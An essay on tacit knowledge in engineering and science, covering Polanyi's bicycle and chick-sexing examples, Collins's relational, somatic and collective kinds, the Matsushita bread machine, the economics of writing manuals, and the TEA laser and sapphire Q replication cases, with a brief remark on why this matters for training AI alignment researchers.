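# Tacit knowledge and engineering judgment: what design rules leave out and how it is passed on

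## What is tacit knowledge?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. Explicit knowledge is what people have set down in words, formulas, drawings or code that a trained reader can use. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi brought the idea of tacit knowledge into philosophy in the 1950s, and scholars have argued since then about how much of skilled work it covers.

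Chick-sexing, or telling male chicks from female ones, is a common example of tacit knowledge. Hatcheries save money if they can do it soon after hatching, when the two look almost alike. The philosopher Tim Thornton's *Tacit knowledge second stab* (In the Space of Reasons, 2020) collects figures on how the skill improves with practice. A newly qualified chick-sexer with four to six weeks of training sorts 200 birds in 25 minutes and gets 95% right. After years of practice, a sexer sorts 1,000 to 1,400 an hour and gets 98% right. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, writing in 1986, gave the impression that sexers could not explain how they did it.

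Thornton warns that this makes the skill sound more mysterious than it was. It rested on a simple theory, that male and female chicks differ in their genitals. Learners often worked from diagrams, which they later outgrew. They had to judge at once because handling the chick changed the visual cue. So part of the skill was on paper, but not the trained ability to see the difference.

The manuals, papers and design codes of engineers and scientists have similar gaps. (A design code is a published set of rules that a structure or machine must satisfy.) Some of what they leave out could be written down with enough effort. Some has so far been passed on only through apprenticeship, in which a learner works beside a more experienced practitioner who shows, watches and corrects. Some may not be knowledge at all, but a prejudice that the members of a trade share and mistake for judgment. These are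 hard to tell apart because they all feel the same to the person who has them.

Telling these apart matters for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their designers and users intend. The field is young and has few agreed standards, so it depends on individual researchers' sense of which problems and experiments are worth the effort. Newcomers can learn that sense by reading if researchers can write it down, but if it takes a mentor, the field can grow only as fast as mentors can take people on. Feedback is also slower than in a hatchery, which soon finds out which chicks were hens. An alignment researcher may wait years to learn whether a line of work was any good, so a bad habit of mind can last a long time.

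### Attending from one thing to another

Michael Polanyi became interested in tacit knowledge through scientific research. He held the chair of physical chemistry at Manchester from 1933 and exchanged it in 1948 for one in social sciences (infed, *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he recalled noticing some twenty years earlier that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry. His slogan, "we can know more than we can tell," comes from *The Tacit Dimension*, a short book published the same year.

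He also had a theory of why. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) asks the reader to imagine feeling their way blindfolded with a stick. At first you feel the stick jerk against your hand. With practice you stop noticing the jerks, though your hand still receives them, and feel the tip knocking against things instead. Polanyi called the awareness of the jerks *subsidiary* and the awareness of the things the stick touches *focal*, and said that we attend *from* the clues *to* the whole they make up. Similarly, a carpenter using a hammer watches the nail and feels the head land on it, though only the handle touches the carpenter's palm.

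Nobody can use a clue and focus on it at the same time. A pianist who concentrates on their fingers may be unable to keep playing, and a word loses its meaning when someone repeats it twenty times while concentrating on their lips and tongue. On Polanyi's account, this is why experts have trouble describing their own skill, since they must focus on a clue to report it and can then no longer use it.

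Subsidiary awareness can be conscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of the body, but still could not state the principles that keep a skier upright. Some clues do lie below awareness, and Polanyi cited experiments by Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary as evidence. They flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when a "shock syllable" appeared, yet failed to identify those syllables when questioned. (The psychologist Charles Eriksen disputed the result in 1956 and accepted it in 1960.) Polanyi paid too little attention to the fact that the experimenters knew exactly which syllables brought the shock and could have printed the list. The subjects knew more than *they* could tell, but other people could have put that knowledge into words.

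### The bicycle

Polanyi's most famous example, from his main book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), has the same feature. He observed that cyclists keep their balance without knowing the principle behind it, and then he explained that principle. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve produces a centrifugal force that pushes the rider back up.

The arithmetic is short. Let bicycle and rider, of mass $m$ and with their centre of mass at a distance $h$ from the ground contact, lean at an angle $\alpha$ from the vertical while moving at speed $v$ round a curve of radius $r$. Gravity tips them further over with a turning effect $mgh\sin\alpha$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The centrifugal force tips them back with $(mv^2/r)\,h\cos\alpha$. The two balance when

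$$\tan\alpha = \frac{v^2}{gr}, \qquad\text{so for small angles}\qquad r \approx \frac{v^2}{g\alpha}.$$

Leaving out the constant, this is the rule as Polanyi stated it in 1966: $r \sim v^2/\alpha$. The curvature of the turn, $1/r$, must grow in proportion to the lean and shrink with the square of the speed. At 5 metres a second, a lean of 5 degrees calls for a curve of about 29 metres' radius; at half that speed the radius drops to about 7 metres. (Strictly, a curve of exactly this radius only stops the lean from growing. To come upright the rider has to turn a little tighter.)

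Few cyclists could state this formula, and it would not help a learner. The learner would have to estimate an angle and a speed, apply the formula and turn the handlebars to match before falling. This would also mean focusing on things that a rider relies on without paying attention to them. Polanyi calls such knowledge "ineffectual, unless known tacitly". His claim rests on argument, not experiment, but few people who have taught a child to ride would doubt it.

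Gourlay, in *Tacit knowledge*, calls Polanyi's account of the physics of cycling completely wrong, citing Doyle's 1988 study of the marks that wet tyres leave on dry ground. Riders believe that they begin a turn by steering the way they want to go, but in a quick turn the front wheel briefly points the other way. Riders thus misdescribe their own skill, but this undermines Polanyi's account less than Gourlay thinks. The brief swerve makes the bicycle lean into the coming turn, and the rider then steers towards the lean, as Polanyi said.

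Gourlay objects more convincingly that a formula can describe what riders do without the riders following it, even tacitly. Kepler's laws similarly describe the motion of planets, which have no knowledge at all. Calling the formula the riders' "tacit knowledge" may only relabel something nobody has explained.

Later measurements also show how much the formula leaves out. According to the Swiss Physical Society's *Physics of bicycle riding*, the centrifugal force is too weak to hold the bicycle up at very low speeds, and a different force, produced by turning the handlebars quickly, takes over. In *On the Skill of Balancing While Riding a Bicycle*, Cain, Ashton-Miller and Perkins (2016) tested seven keen cyclists and seven occasional riders on an instrumented bicycle on rollers. The two groups balanced about equally well at the slowest speed, but the keen cyclists balanced better at higher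 speeds by using their lean more and their steering less. Their advantage did not come from a better command of Polanyi's rule, which shows that a written account of a skill can be correct and still leave out what makes some people better at it than others.

### Maxims, connoisseurs and lost crafts

Polanyi wrote in *Personal Knowledge* that "Rules of art can be useful, but they do not determine the practice" (quoted in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts*, 2020). He called such rules *maxims*, and held that they help only someone who can fit them into a practical grasp of the art. "Keep your eye on the ball" corrects a batsman but means almost nothing to someone who has never held a bat. Polanyi also described a learner who has memorised a driving manual without ever having seen a car. The learner has to use the manual as material for practice, matching the pictures to the parts, sitting at the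 wheel and trying things, and has more or less stopped thinking of the text by the time it has served its purpose.

Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* explains that Polanyi used *connoisseurship* for skill in judging rather than doing, from assessing a wine to reading an X-ray. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out true shapes in a picture of a lung. A photograph records more than any description, but in a story Polanyi tells, the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking about.

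People learn such things by watching a master and copying. In a passage that Gulick quotes, Polanyi held that an apprentice absorbs a craft's rules this way without noticing, including rules that the master follows but could not state. Polanyi used research as an example. In a line quoted in the collection *Michael Polanyi*, he wrote that hundreds of universities taught the contents of science, while the art of doing research had not yet reached many of them. He also wrote, in a line from the same collection, that the learner must surrender "uncritically" to the imitation of another. Polanyi accepted this, but an apprentice who adopts hidden rules uncritically also adopts the master's errors and cannot tell the two apart at the time.

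Polanyi concluded that if skills can be passed on only by example, a craft dies when nobody practises it for a generation. His example of a lost craft was the making of Antonio Stradivari's violins. He worried about mathematics on similar grounds, and nLab's *Michael Polanyi* quotes him as saying that the community that keeps it going would be impossible to restore once broken.

Stradivari's violin making is an awkward example of tacit knowledge. He passed the business to two sons, but their instruments never matched his, according to Science History Institute's *Stradivari and the Search for Brilliance*. If that is right, the skill failed to pass even between people who shared a trade and a family. It is also uncertain how much skill there was to lose. Nearly every concert soloist prefers a Stradivari or one of its old Italian rivals, but ChemistryViews' *Do Stradivarius violins really sound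 better than all the rest?* treats the superiority of these violins as debatable. The soloists' preference may reflect a prejudice shared across the profession.

The history of chick-sexing also includes evidence against Polanyi's view, because one farmer seems to have learned the skill without a master. In the Space of Reasons describes how Kojima, a poultry farmer from Nagoya, read about the published theory and taught himself, starting with chicks 60 days old, then 30, then progressively younger ones.

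### Why rules run out

In 1945, before Polanyi had published any of this, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle reached a similar conclusion without relying on psychology. He argued against the view that acting intelligently means consulting a true proposition and then putting it into practice.

An engineer may have the rule "use a larger safety factor where the loads are uncertain" (the safety factor is the ratio of the load a part can bear to the load it is expected to bear). To apply it, the engineer has to judge whether the loads in a particular design count as uncertain, and can do so well or badly. If judging well required a further rule about what counts as uncertain, applying that rule well would require another, and so on, and nobody would ever finish a design. People do finish designs, so at some point they must apply a rule skilfully without consulting a further one. Ryle concluded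 that knowing how to do something is more basic than knowing that something is true.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle in 2001 that people often act on knowledge without consulting it first. Someone who turns a doorknob uses the knowledge that turning it opens the door, without reciting that fact. If they are right, the regress never starts, and know-how may be knowledge of facts after all. This is a serious reply, but it is little help to people who write manuals, because the reader still has to apply each rule and a manual can't do that for them. The regress argument doesn't show which gaps the rules must leave, since an author can always fill a particular gap with another rule.

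The historian of science Thomas Kuhn applied this idea to scientific training in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and its 1970 postscript, where he acknowledged Polanyi. Kuhn noted that physics students often follow a chapter well but cannot do the problems at the end. They become able to do them when they learn to see a new problem as similar to one they have already solved. Kuhn called these solved problems exemplars, and thought that scientists learn much from them that no stated rule contains.

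### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Polanyi's weak claim is that some knowledge goes unsaid. It is true if anyone can perform reliably without being able to say what they rely on, as the cyclists and the people in the shock experiment did. The claim leaves open whether an observer could write the knowledge down. Polanyi granted that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but he thought such studies were always incomplete.

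Polanyi's strong claim, made in 1966, is that "all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge". For this to be true, every statement, however precise, would have to depend on something unstated in the person who understands or applies it, and stating that would have to leave something else unstated. Ryle's regress argument, if it works, shows roughly this. Polanyi himself argued that we recognise anything at all by relying on particulars we are not attending to. Thornton (In the Space of Reasons) doubts this, because you may be unable to give an informative account of how you recognise the colour of a patch when there are no further features you are relying on. To cover such cases, Polanyi had to say that people have subsidiary awareness of traces in their own brains, which Thornton finds implausible.

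The word "tacit" is also used broadly. Thornton quotes a Polanyi scholar who finds nine sorts of thing under it, from the body's automatic physiology to grammar. Because the term covers so much, the claim that all knowledge depends on something tacit is hard to deny but not very informative.

Neither claim settles whether a given piece of expertise could go into a manual. That depends on a distinction that Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, takes from the educational researcher Georg Hans Neuweg. Sometimes other people can state knowledge that the person using it cannot, as when a physicist states the rules that a cyclist unknowingly follows. There may also be knowledge that nobody could ever state as propositions. Malik places Polanyi among those who believe in this second kind, but Polanyi's best-documented examples are of the first.

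The strong claim may be true without causing working engineers any trouble. Even if every clause of a design code depends on unstated knowledge, engineers who already have that knowledge can still use the code. Problems arise when a reader lacks the knowledge and the writer does not realise it, as has happened when laboratories tried to copy one another's experiments. Whether a fuller explanation would then help depends on why the knowledge was left unstated. The sociologist Harry Collins later used these reasons to divide tacit knowledge into three kinds.

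## Which tacit knowledge could be written down in principle?

Collins (2010) devotes half of *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* to what counts as putting knowledge into words, before he divides tacit knowledge into kinds. His basic unit is the *string*, which is any physical thing with a pattern on it, such as ink on paper, sound waves in air or a magnetic tape. A string has no meaning in itself, but it can produce effects mechanically, as a program does in a computer, or a person who knows how to interpret it can find meaning in it. Collins calls knowledge explicit if people can pass it on through strings, which means a messenger can deliver it without understanding it.

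Collins then separated four things people may mean when they call knowledge "explicable":

- **Elaboration.** A longer explanation works where a short one failed.
- **Transformation.** Someone changes the physical form of a string so that it works better, for instance by enlarging print that is too small to read.
- **Mechanisation.** Someone builds a machine that does what the person did.
- **Explanation.** A scientist describes the causes behind what the person does, whether or not the description helps anybody to do it.

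Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle makes the skill explicable in the fourth sense. It might also help an engineer build a robot cyclist, which would make the skill explicable in the third sense.

"Cannot" is also ambiguous, and Collins listed eight grades of it. "I cannot tell you because it's a secret" is a weak one, "we cannot run a mile in less than two minutes" is stronger, and "we cannot travel faster than light" is stronger still.

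### Three obstacles

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that one person could tell another but has not. When the physicist Bob Harrison set out to build a TEA laser, a kind of gas laser, he knew that the leads from the top capacitors to the electrodes had to be short. His leads looked short to him, but the laser did not work. To make them short enough, he had to mount the heavy capacitors upside down in a steel frame. Physicists later understood that the inductance of the leads (their opposition to changes in current) was what mattered, and the rule became explicit, with a maximum lead length of 8 inches.

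Collins gave five reasons why such things go unsaid. People keep secrets, some things are much easier to point at than to describe, and writing everything down would take too much work. The teller may also not realise what the listener lacks, or may not know that a habit matters at all. Any one piece of relational knowledge can be told, but Collins thought people could never tell all of it at once, since there will always be secrets and things nobody has noticed yet.

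*Somatic* tacit knowledge comes from the limits of the human body and brain. Collins's engineering example is a paint-spraying robot. A worker sprays a chair while the machine records the movements on tape, and the machine then repeats them on the next chair. The worker may be unable to describe the movements, and a novice could not follow a description fast enough, but mechanisation avoids both problems. A scientific account of the nerves and muscles involved would also count as making the skill explicit. Collins suggested that people could even cycle by following a rule book on a small asteroid, where gravity is so weak that a rider would have time to look up which way to steer.

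*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in the community's life. The paint sprayer also has some of this knowledge, and uses it to judge how thick the coat should be and which surfaces to skimp on if the paint runs low. Those judgments depend on what paint costs, how people use chairs and what counts as a satisfactory job, none of which is on the tape. Likewise, a cyclist in traffic has to know how to catch a driver's eye, and the conventions differ between Amsterdam and Delhi. When Collins visited China in 2005, his driver left an elevated highway by going down the on-ramp against the oncoming cars, and the Chinese passengers saw nothing unusual in it.

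Collins wrote that nobody could foresee how to make collective knowledge explicit in any of the four senses. Doing so would require a machine that could absorb a community's ways and keep up as they changed. He did not claim to have proved this impossible, and part of his forecast already looks wrong, since driverless taxis now carry passengers through ordinary city traffic. Collins had argued that a trained neural network makes something explicit because anyone can copy its numbers into another computer. By that standard, engineers have made some of the skill of driving in traffic explicit, although reading the numbers would not make anyone a better driver.

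Most jobs involve all three kinds of knowledge. The philosopher Charles Lowney, reviewing the book in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), gave a master craftsman's skill as an example of the relational kind. Collins replied in the same issue that this was a mistake, since no trade belongs wholly to one kind. The scheme is more useful when applied to single actions than to occupations.

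### The bread machine

The management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi argued in 1995 that companies create knowledge partly by making their workers' tacit knowledge explicit. In their best-known case, engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita could not get a prototype home bread-making machine to knead dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer there, trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers added ribs inside the machine to reproduce the movement, and this solved the problem. Nonaka and Takeuchi concluded that the baker's tacit knowledge was now in the machine and its manual.

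Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested the claim by making bread with and without a machine and comparing what people did in each case. They distinguished two types of action. In a *mimeomorphic* action, such as pressing a start button, the same movements work every time, so a machine can copy them. In a *polimorphic* action, the right movements depend on the social situation, so copying what somebody did last time may not work.

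The machine took over the kneading. The user still measures the ingredients, but this is now a different sort of action. A baker judges the salt by eye and to taste, while the machine's owner fills a measuring cup and levels it off as the manual instructs. The owner still chooses which bread to make. Someone also has to judge whether the loaf is good enough, and Collins counts that judgment as collective knowledge.

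Collins and Ribeiro have the stronger argument, but Nonaka and Takeuchi were right about the twist. Tanaka noticed something that nobody had told the engineers, and they built it into the machine. Capturing one movement doesn't mean capturing all of a baker's skill, though. The machine also works partly because its makers changed the job, replacing judgments about ingredients with fixed quantities. An engineer who hears that a machine has captured an expert's skill can check by listing the actions involved and asking who or what now performs each one.

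### Does a community know anything?

Collins's critics disagree with him about the judgment that a loaf is good enough. He meant "collective" literally. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, Taber explains that Collins likened the brains in a society to the connected neurones in a single brain, and individuals to parasites on what the society knows.

The social theorist Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, objects that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn from one another. Driving styles, for example, differ between countries, newcomers pick up the local style by driving there, and people who move away get out of practice. A store of knowledge held in common by a society would explain all of this, but so would purely private habits, which each driver corrects in response to hooting and near misses until they fit with everyone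 else's.

Collins compared the social to gravity as Newton understood it, which nobody can see or touch but whose effects are evident. This doesn't answer Turner, because private habits would have the same effects. Turner is right that the evidence doesn't prove there is a collective store of tacit knowledge.

The dispute matters to someone trying to write a trade down, but a newcomer can ignore it because learning the trade requires contact with other people on either account. If Turner is right, two engineers in the same firm may reach the same verdicts by different routes, so an interview with one of them will not reveal what the firm as a whole knows. Turner (2012), in *Making the Tacit Explicit*, also argues that people who articulate their tacit knowledge construct new statements for a particular audience rather than retrieve sentences already in their heads. An explanation that helps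 a colleague may therefore be useless to a student, who would need a different explanation of the same skill.

### Telling, showing and choosing not to tell

Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, complains that Collins describes tasks and loses sight of what people know. Collins could touch-type but could not write out the keyboard layout from memory. He also pointed out that a machine could type from clear print as fast as any human, and he thought the limits on human typists had nothing to do with "knowledge as knowledge". Thornton asks why facts about a machine should make a typist's knowledge any less tacit.

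They are answering different questions. The owner of a paint shop may only want to know whether spraying can continue without the sprayer, and mechanisation shows that it can. But a trainee sprayer learns nothing from the tape. Collins partly conceded the difficulty in his reply to reviewers. He wanted to treat knowledge as "stuff" that passes between people, but he also held that only humans know anything, and he admitted that he had not found the right way to combine the two views.

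Thornton also doubts whether the short laser lead was knowledge at all before anyone understood it. Some builders copied the short leads of earlier lasers without knowing that the length mattered. They got the length right by luck, since they would have copied a useless feature just as faithfully.

In their 2013 book *Tacit Knowledge*, Neil Gascoigne and Thornton argue instead that practical knowledge often cannot be stated in general terms, but that someone who has it can still convey it in context, by demonstrating and saying "like this". A welder who cannot define a sound weld in words may still be able to point to one. Thornton draws on Wittgenstein, who denied that a teacher who explains by examples is holding back a fuller explanation: "Every explanation which I can give myself I give to him too."

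*A Toolkit for Travelling Facts*, a paper from a London School of Economics project, raises a similar doubt about Polanyi's account of apprenticeship, arguing that if apprentices learn by copying gestures, surely somebody could describe or draw those gestures. Collins could accept much of this, since he already classed knowledge that people can convey only by pointing as relational. But showing works only if the learner can see the difference. Polanyi's medical students still needed weeks of practice with the X-ray in front of them.

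The philosophers Léna Soler and Sjoerd Zwart question both the name and the definition of the relational class, and find that it differs in principle from the other two. Collins's example of a warehouseman shows why. The man can fetch any part on request but could not list where everything is, so Collins says he has somatic knowledge. The firm could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue. If it decides that keeping him is cheaper, Collins classes the knowledge as relational. The same knowledge thus falls into two classes, because the first depends on how the man's memory works and the second on what the firm chose to pay for.

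Soler and Zwart recommend that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicable should say for whom, when, and in which of the four senses. They also point out that Collins's scheme seems to have no place for tacit knowledge that is both individual and intellectual. This is a serious gap for engineering, because an engineer who senses which term in a calculation can safely be ignored is using an intellectual skill, and may have developed it alone.

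People may also have an interest in what counts as tacit. Collins quotes an account of Japanese pottery in which a master turns away an apprentice's questions, and learners speak of "stealing the master's secrets". Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, observes that both sides in labour conflicts, and professions defending their autonomy, have exploited the ambiguity between tacit and explicit. Workers whom a manual could replace have a reason to say that no manual is possible, while their employer has a reason to say that the manual is complete.

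### What writing it down would cost

Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, accept that some knowledge may be impossible to articulate, but argue that most of what people call tacit has stayed unwritten because of the costs and incentives of writing it down. A group can also seem to rely on tacit knowledge because its members learned the manual long ago and no longer consult it.

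A simple model shows how this works. Suppose that writing a manual and keeping it up to date costs $F$, that training one person costs $a$ without the manual and $r$ with it, and that $n$ people need training. The manual pays for itself when

$$F + nr < na, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n > \frac{F}{a-r} \quad (a>r).$$

If the manual costs £60,000 and cuts the cost of training from £5,000 to £3,000 a head, the firm must train more than 30 people to save money. A firm that trains one warehouseman every twenty years will never write it, however easy the knowledge is to state. If the manual doesn't make training cheaper, $r$ equals $a$ and no number of trainees will recover its cost. Most of Collins's somatic and collective cases are like this. He and the economists therefore disagree largely about how often $a-r$ is close to zero, which people can measure case by case.

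Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, reply that the economists conflate knowing facts about the world with having a skill. They add that people can rarely write down a body of knowledge without losing something. This second point casts doubt on the model above, which assumes that a trainee who learns from the manual ends up as good as one who learned without it. If trainees who use the manual become slightly worse engineers, the comparison has to include that loss as well as the saving on training.

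There is little evidence on how much tacit knowledge is merely unsaid. The physician Stephen Henry, whose review also appeared in the Polanyi Society journal, describes a study in which he and his colleagues filmed routine visits to the doctor and then interviewed doctors and patients about the recordings. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things that people had failed to notice during the visit. Interviews can only collect what people manage to put into words, so they would miss most of the somatic and collective knowledge, however much there was. The study therefore supports the economists less than it appears to.

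### What to ask before calling know-how unwritable

Put together, these positions suggest some questions to ask about any piece of know-how:

1. Do people who have it get better results than people who don't? If nobody has checked, it may be a shared habit like copying a useless feature of a laser.
2. Who needs it, and for what? A machine that does the job is enough for a factory owner but not for a school.
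3. Has anyone tested a written account on a reader? The writer can give a competent outsider the best available description, with pictures and samples, watch where the outsider goes wrong, add what was missing and try again with someone new. If the failures become fewer with each round, the knowledge was relational.
4. Can the reader say what to do and still not do it? Then more text is unlikely to help, and the choice is between practice and a machine.
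5. Does the right answer change from place to place or from year to year? A written account may work for a while, but someone in touch with the community will have to keep revising it.
6. What would writing it down cost, and who would lose by it? An expert's own statement that the thing can't be put into words is weak evidence if the expert's job depends on it.

The third question takes the most work to answer, and people often skip it. A single failed manual shows only that its writer did not know what a particular reader lacked, not that the knowledge can't be written down.

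## Why do laboratories fail to copy results from published papers?

A laboratory that tries to repeat a published experiment tests whether the written account is enough for a competent outsider to work from. Collins followed two such attempts in physics. In both, the original result turned out to be real, so something other than a false result must explain the failures along the way.

### A laser that nobody built from paper

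In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. These lasers need an even electrical discharge, but in dense gas the discharge tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this with pulses too short for an arc to form, sent across the laser instead of along it. The laboratory had a working device early in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970, when it announced the TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure"). The apparatus was small and fairly cheap. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

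Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, tried to find everyone in Britain who was building a TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he asked at each laboratory for the names of others, and found two government laboratories and five university departments this way. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, which turned up three laboratories. He also found four through applications for research grants and one through papers that cited the original articles. All of these were already on his list. He interviewed members of all seven laboratories, and later visited the five in North America from which the technique had reached Britain.

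Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. He didn't claim that it was impossible, since a laboratory could always reinvent the device. But the laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser, and often needed to do so several times. Four of the twelve transfers of knowledge he traced involved a longer stay, such as a fellowship or a student placement. Learning through go-betweens didn't work. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

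The leads that defeated Bob Harrison show what a visitor could pick up. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained how builders came to make them too long. A circuit diagram shows a line from the capacitor to the top electrode but not how long the wire should be, so people working from the diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. A visitor to a working laser would have seen it mounted close to the electrode. The extra length matters because it adds inductance, which slows the pulse. A capacitor $C$ discharging through an inductance $L$ takes roughly

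$$t = \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{LC}$$

to reach its peak current, so four times the inductance doubles the time and gives an arc longer to form.

Builders of a later design had the opposite problem of trying to meet a requirement that turned out not to matter. The laboratory that supplied the design gave out equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to match it very accurately. One laboratory could not machine them to that accuracy. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that asking around would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The belief that the electrodes had to be so accurate came from people with a working laser, so contact with experts can pass on their mistakes as well as their skill.

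### Secrecy, rivalry and ignorance

Some of these failures have little to do with tacit knowledge in any deep sense, because people were withholding information. Collins thought that scientists wrote the early articles mainly to claim priority. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article was "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. In Britain nobody refused a visit, but some hosts answered only the questions that visitors asked, knowing that a visitor would not think of the important ones. The university groups saw one another as competitors, and they made no new contacts when Collins told them who else was building the laser. The British defence laboratory helped nearly everyone, apparently because it was so far ahead that it had nothing to lose by helping.

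Secrecy is only part of the explanation. Even the successful laboratories did not fully understand their own lasers, so they could not have written down what mattered, however honest they were. One scientist had four contradictory theories of how the improved version worked. A member of the Canadian laboratory saw that another group's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant, and said he noticed only because of previous experience. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it work and gave up.

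The telephone calls are evidence against the idea that this knowledge could not be written down. A call carries only words, so an author who had known what the reader would ask could have printed the answer. These readers often lacked a chance to ask questions. By 1974 one article gave scale drawings, part numbers and even instructions for making a special tool, but an American group that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct.

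The case supports Collins less strongly if the articles were poor. In 2021 he remembered "very good information in the journals", but in 1974 he reported that the first full article had too little detail to build from, and that some of his interviewees thought the early articles would mislead more than help. The 1974 account deserves more weight because the events were still fresh. If it is right, many of the failures show only that people could not learn from bad instructions. Collins also admitted that the case was not typical and probably suited his argument unusually well. The field was so new that the builders had not learned its skills in training, and much of the know-how was visible in the apparatus.

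### How long a crystal rings

Collins's second case involved a better-documented method and more willing teachers. The *quality factor*, or $Q$, of an object measures how slowly it stops ringing after something sets it vibrating. A bell with a high $Q$ rings for a long time, on a very pure note. If the object vibrates $f$ times a second, the size of the vibration halves in a time

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{Q\ln 2}{\pi f}.$$

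Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high $Q$, because a pure note is less likely to spread into the frequencies where they hope to find a signal. Sapphire looked like the best material. For about 20 years Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values for it of up to $4\times10^8$ at room temperature. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, and that before the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about $5\times10^7$. At the 40,000 vibrations a second typical of these small crystals, the Moscow figure means that the ringing takes about 37 minutes to halve, against less than five minutes for the best Western result. (Collins's own figure of tens of years seems to come from reading $Q$ as a number of seconds.)

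To measure $Q$, an experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it, pumps out the air, sets the crystal ringing with an electric field and follows the decay with a laser. Energy also leaks into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and the losses add up:

$$\frac{1}{Q_{\text{measured}}} = \frac{1}{Q_{\text{crystal}}} + \frac{1}{Q_{\text{apparatus}}}.$$

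The skill lies in keeping energy from escaping through the apparatus. If a Western crystal was as good as Moscow's best but gave a reading of $5\times10^7$, seven-eighths of the lost energy was escaping that way.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not measure a high $Q$ in either place. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it, but never measured a $Q$ above about $2\times10^7$. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He brought another one in June 1999. After a week with 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a $Q$ above $10^8$, the first in the West. They got a similar result from an American-grown crystal, which makes it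 unlikely that the high values depended on special Russian sapphire. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

### Grease, clamps and patience

The Glasgow group had been hanging its crystals on steel piano wire. Checkhov used very fine Chinese silk and greased it, because a dry thread sticks and slips against the crystal, which drains energy. He had two ways of greasing it. In one, he greased a thicker thread with lard, wiped it, hung the crystal in it to leave a thin ring of fat, and then rehung the crystal on the fine silk. In the other, he ran the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that the results depended on whose ear they used. Their notebook records a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease".

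The clamp had to grip the thread sharply at the point of entry without cutting it, and Checkhov repeatedly adjusted it by tiny amounts. He kept the thread short so that its own vibrations were less likely to match the crystal's. He also accepted a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the pumping time. Above all, he didn't believe a low reading just because it recurred. The Glasgow group used to accept a value that recurred over a morning, while Checkhov would keep measuring for days.

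Collins used the case to list five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists through personal contact. The first four anticipate his later reasons why relational knowledge goes unsaid:

- *Concealed knowledge*: tricks that experimenters keep secret or a journal has no room for.
- *Mismatched salience*: two groups attend to different variables, so neither knows what to mention or ask.
- *Ostensive knowledge*: things that people have to see or feel for themselves.
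- *Unrecognised knowledge*: habits that matter without anyone realising it.
- *Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge*: abilities, such as speaking one's own language correctly, that people acquire by unconscious imitation.

He put the thread's length and the choice of vacuum under the first two headings, and the care taken with the clamp under ostensive knowledge. The grease fit under several headings. He found nothing of the fifth kind, since both groups already shared the general culture of physics. Nearly everything that passed from Moscow to Glasgow would therefore count as relational knowledge in his later scheme, meaning that people could in principle write it down.

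Some of this knowledge was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues stated that a fatty film between thread and crystal was important, and suggested pork fat. It also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, though a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. So the Western groups had access to the facts but couldn't tell which ones deserved a week's work. Careful writing can partly solve this problem, for instance by stating that the drawing is to scale.

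Collins thought there was no vocabulary for the right amount of grease, and described a physicist who could judge it by eye. During Collins's visit the reading came out slightly low, and the physicist said the band of grease had looked a little thin. But he said this after he knew the result. To show that he could see the difference, he would have had to rate a series of bands before measuring them. If his ratings predicted the readings, he could have photographed good and bad bands for other people.

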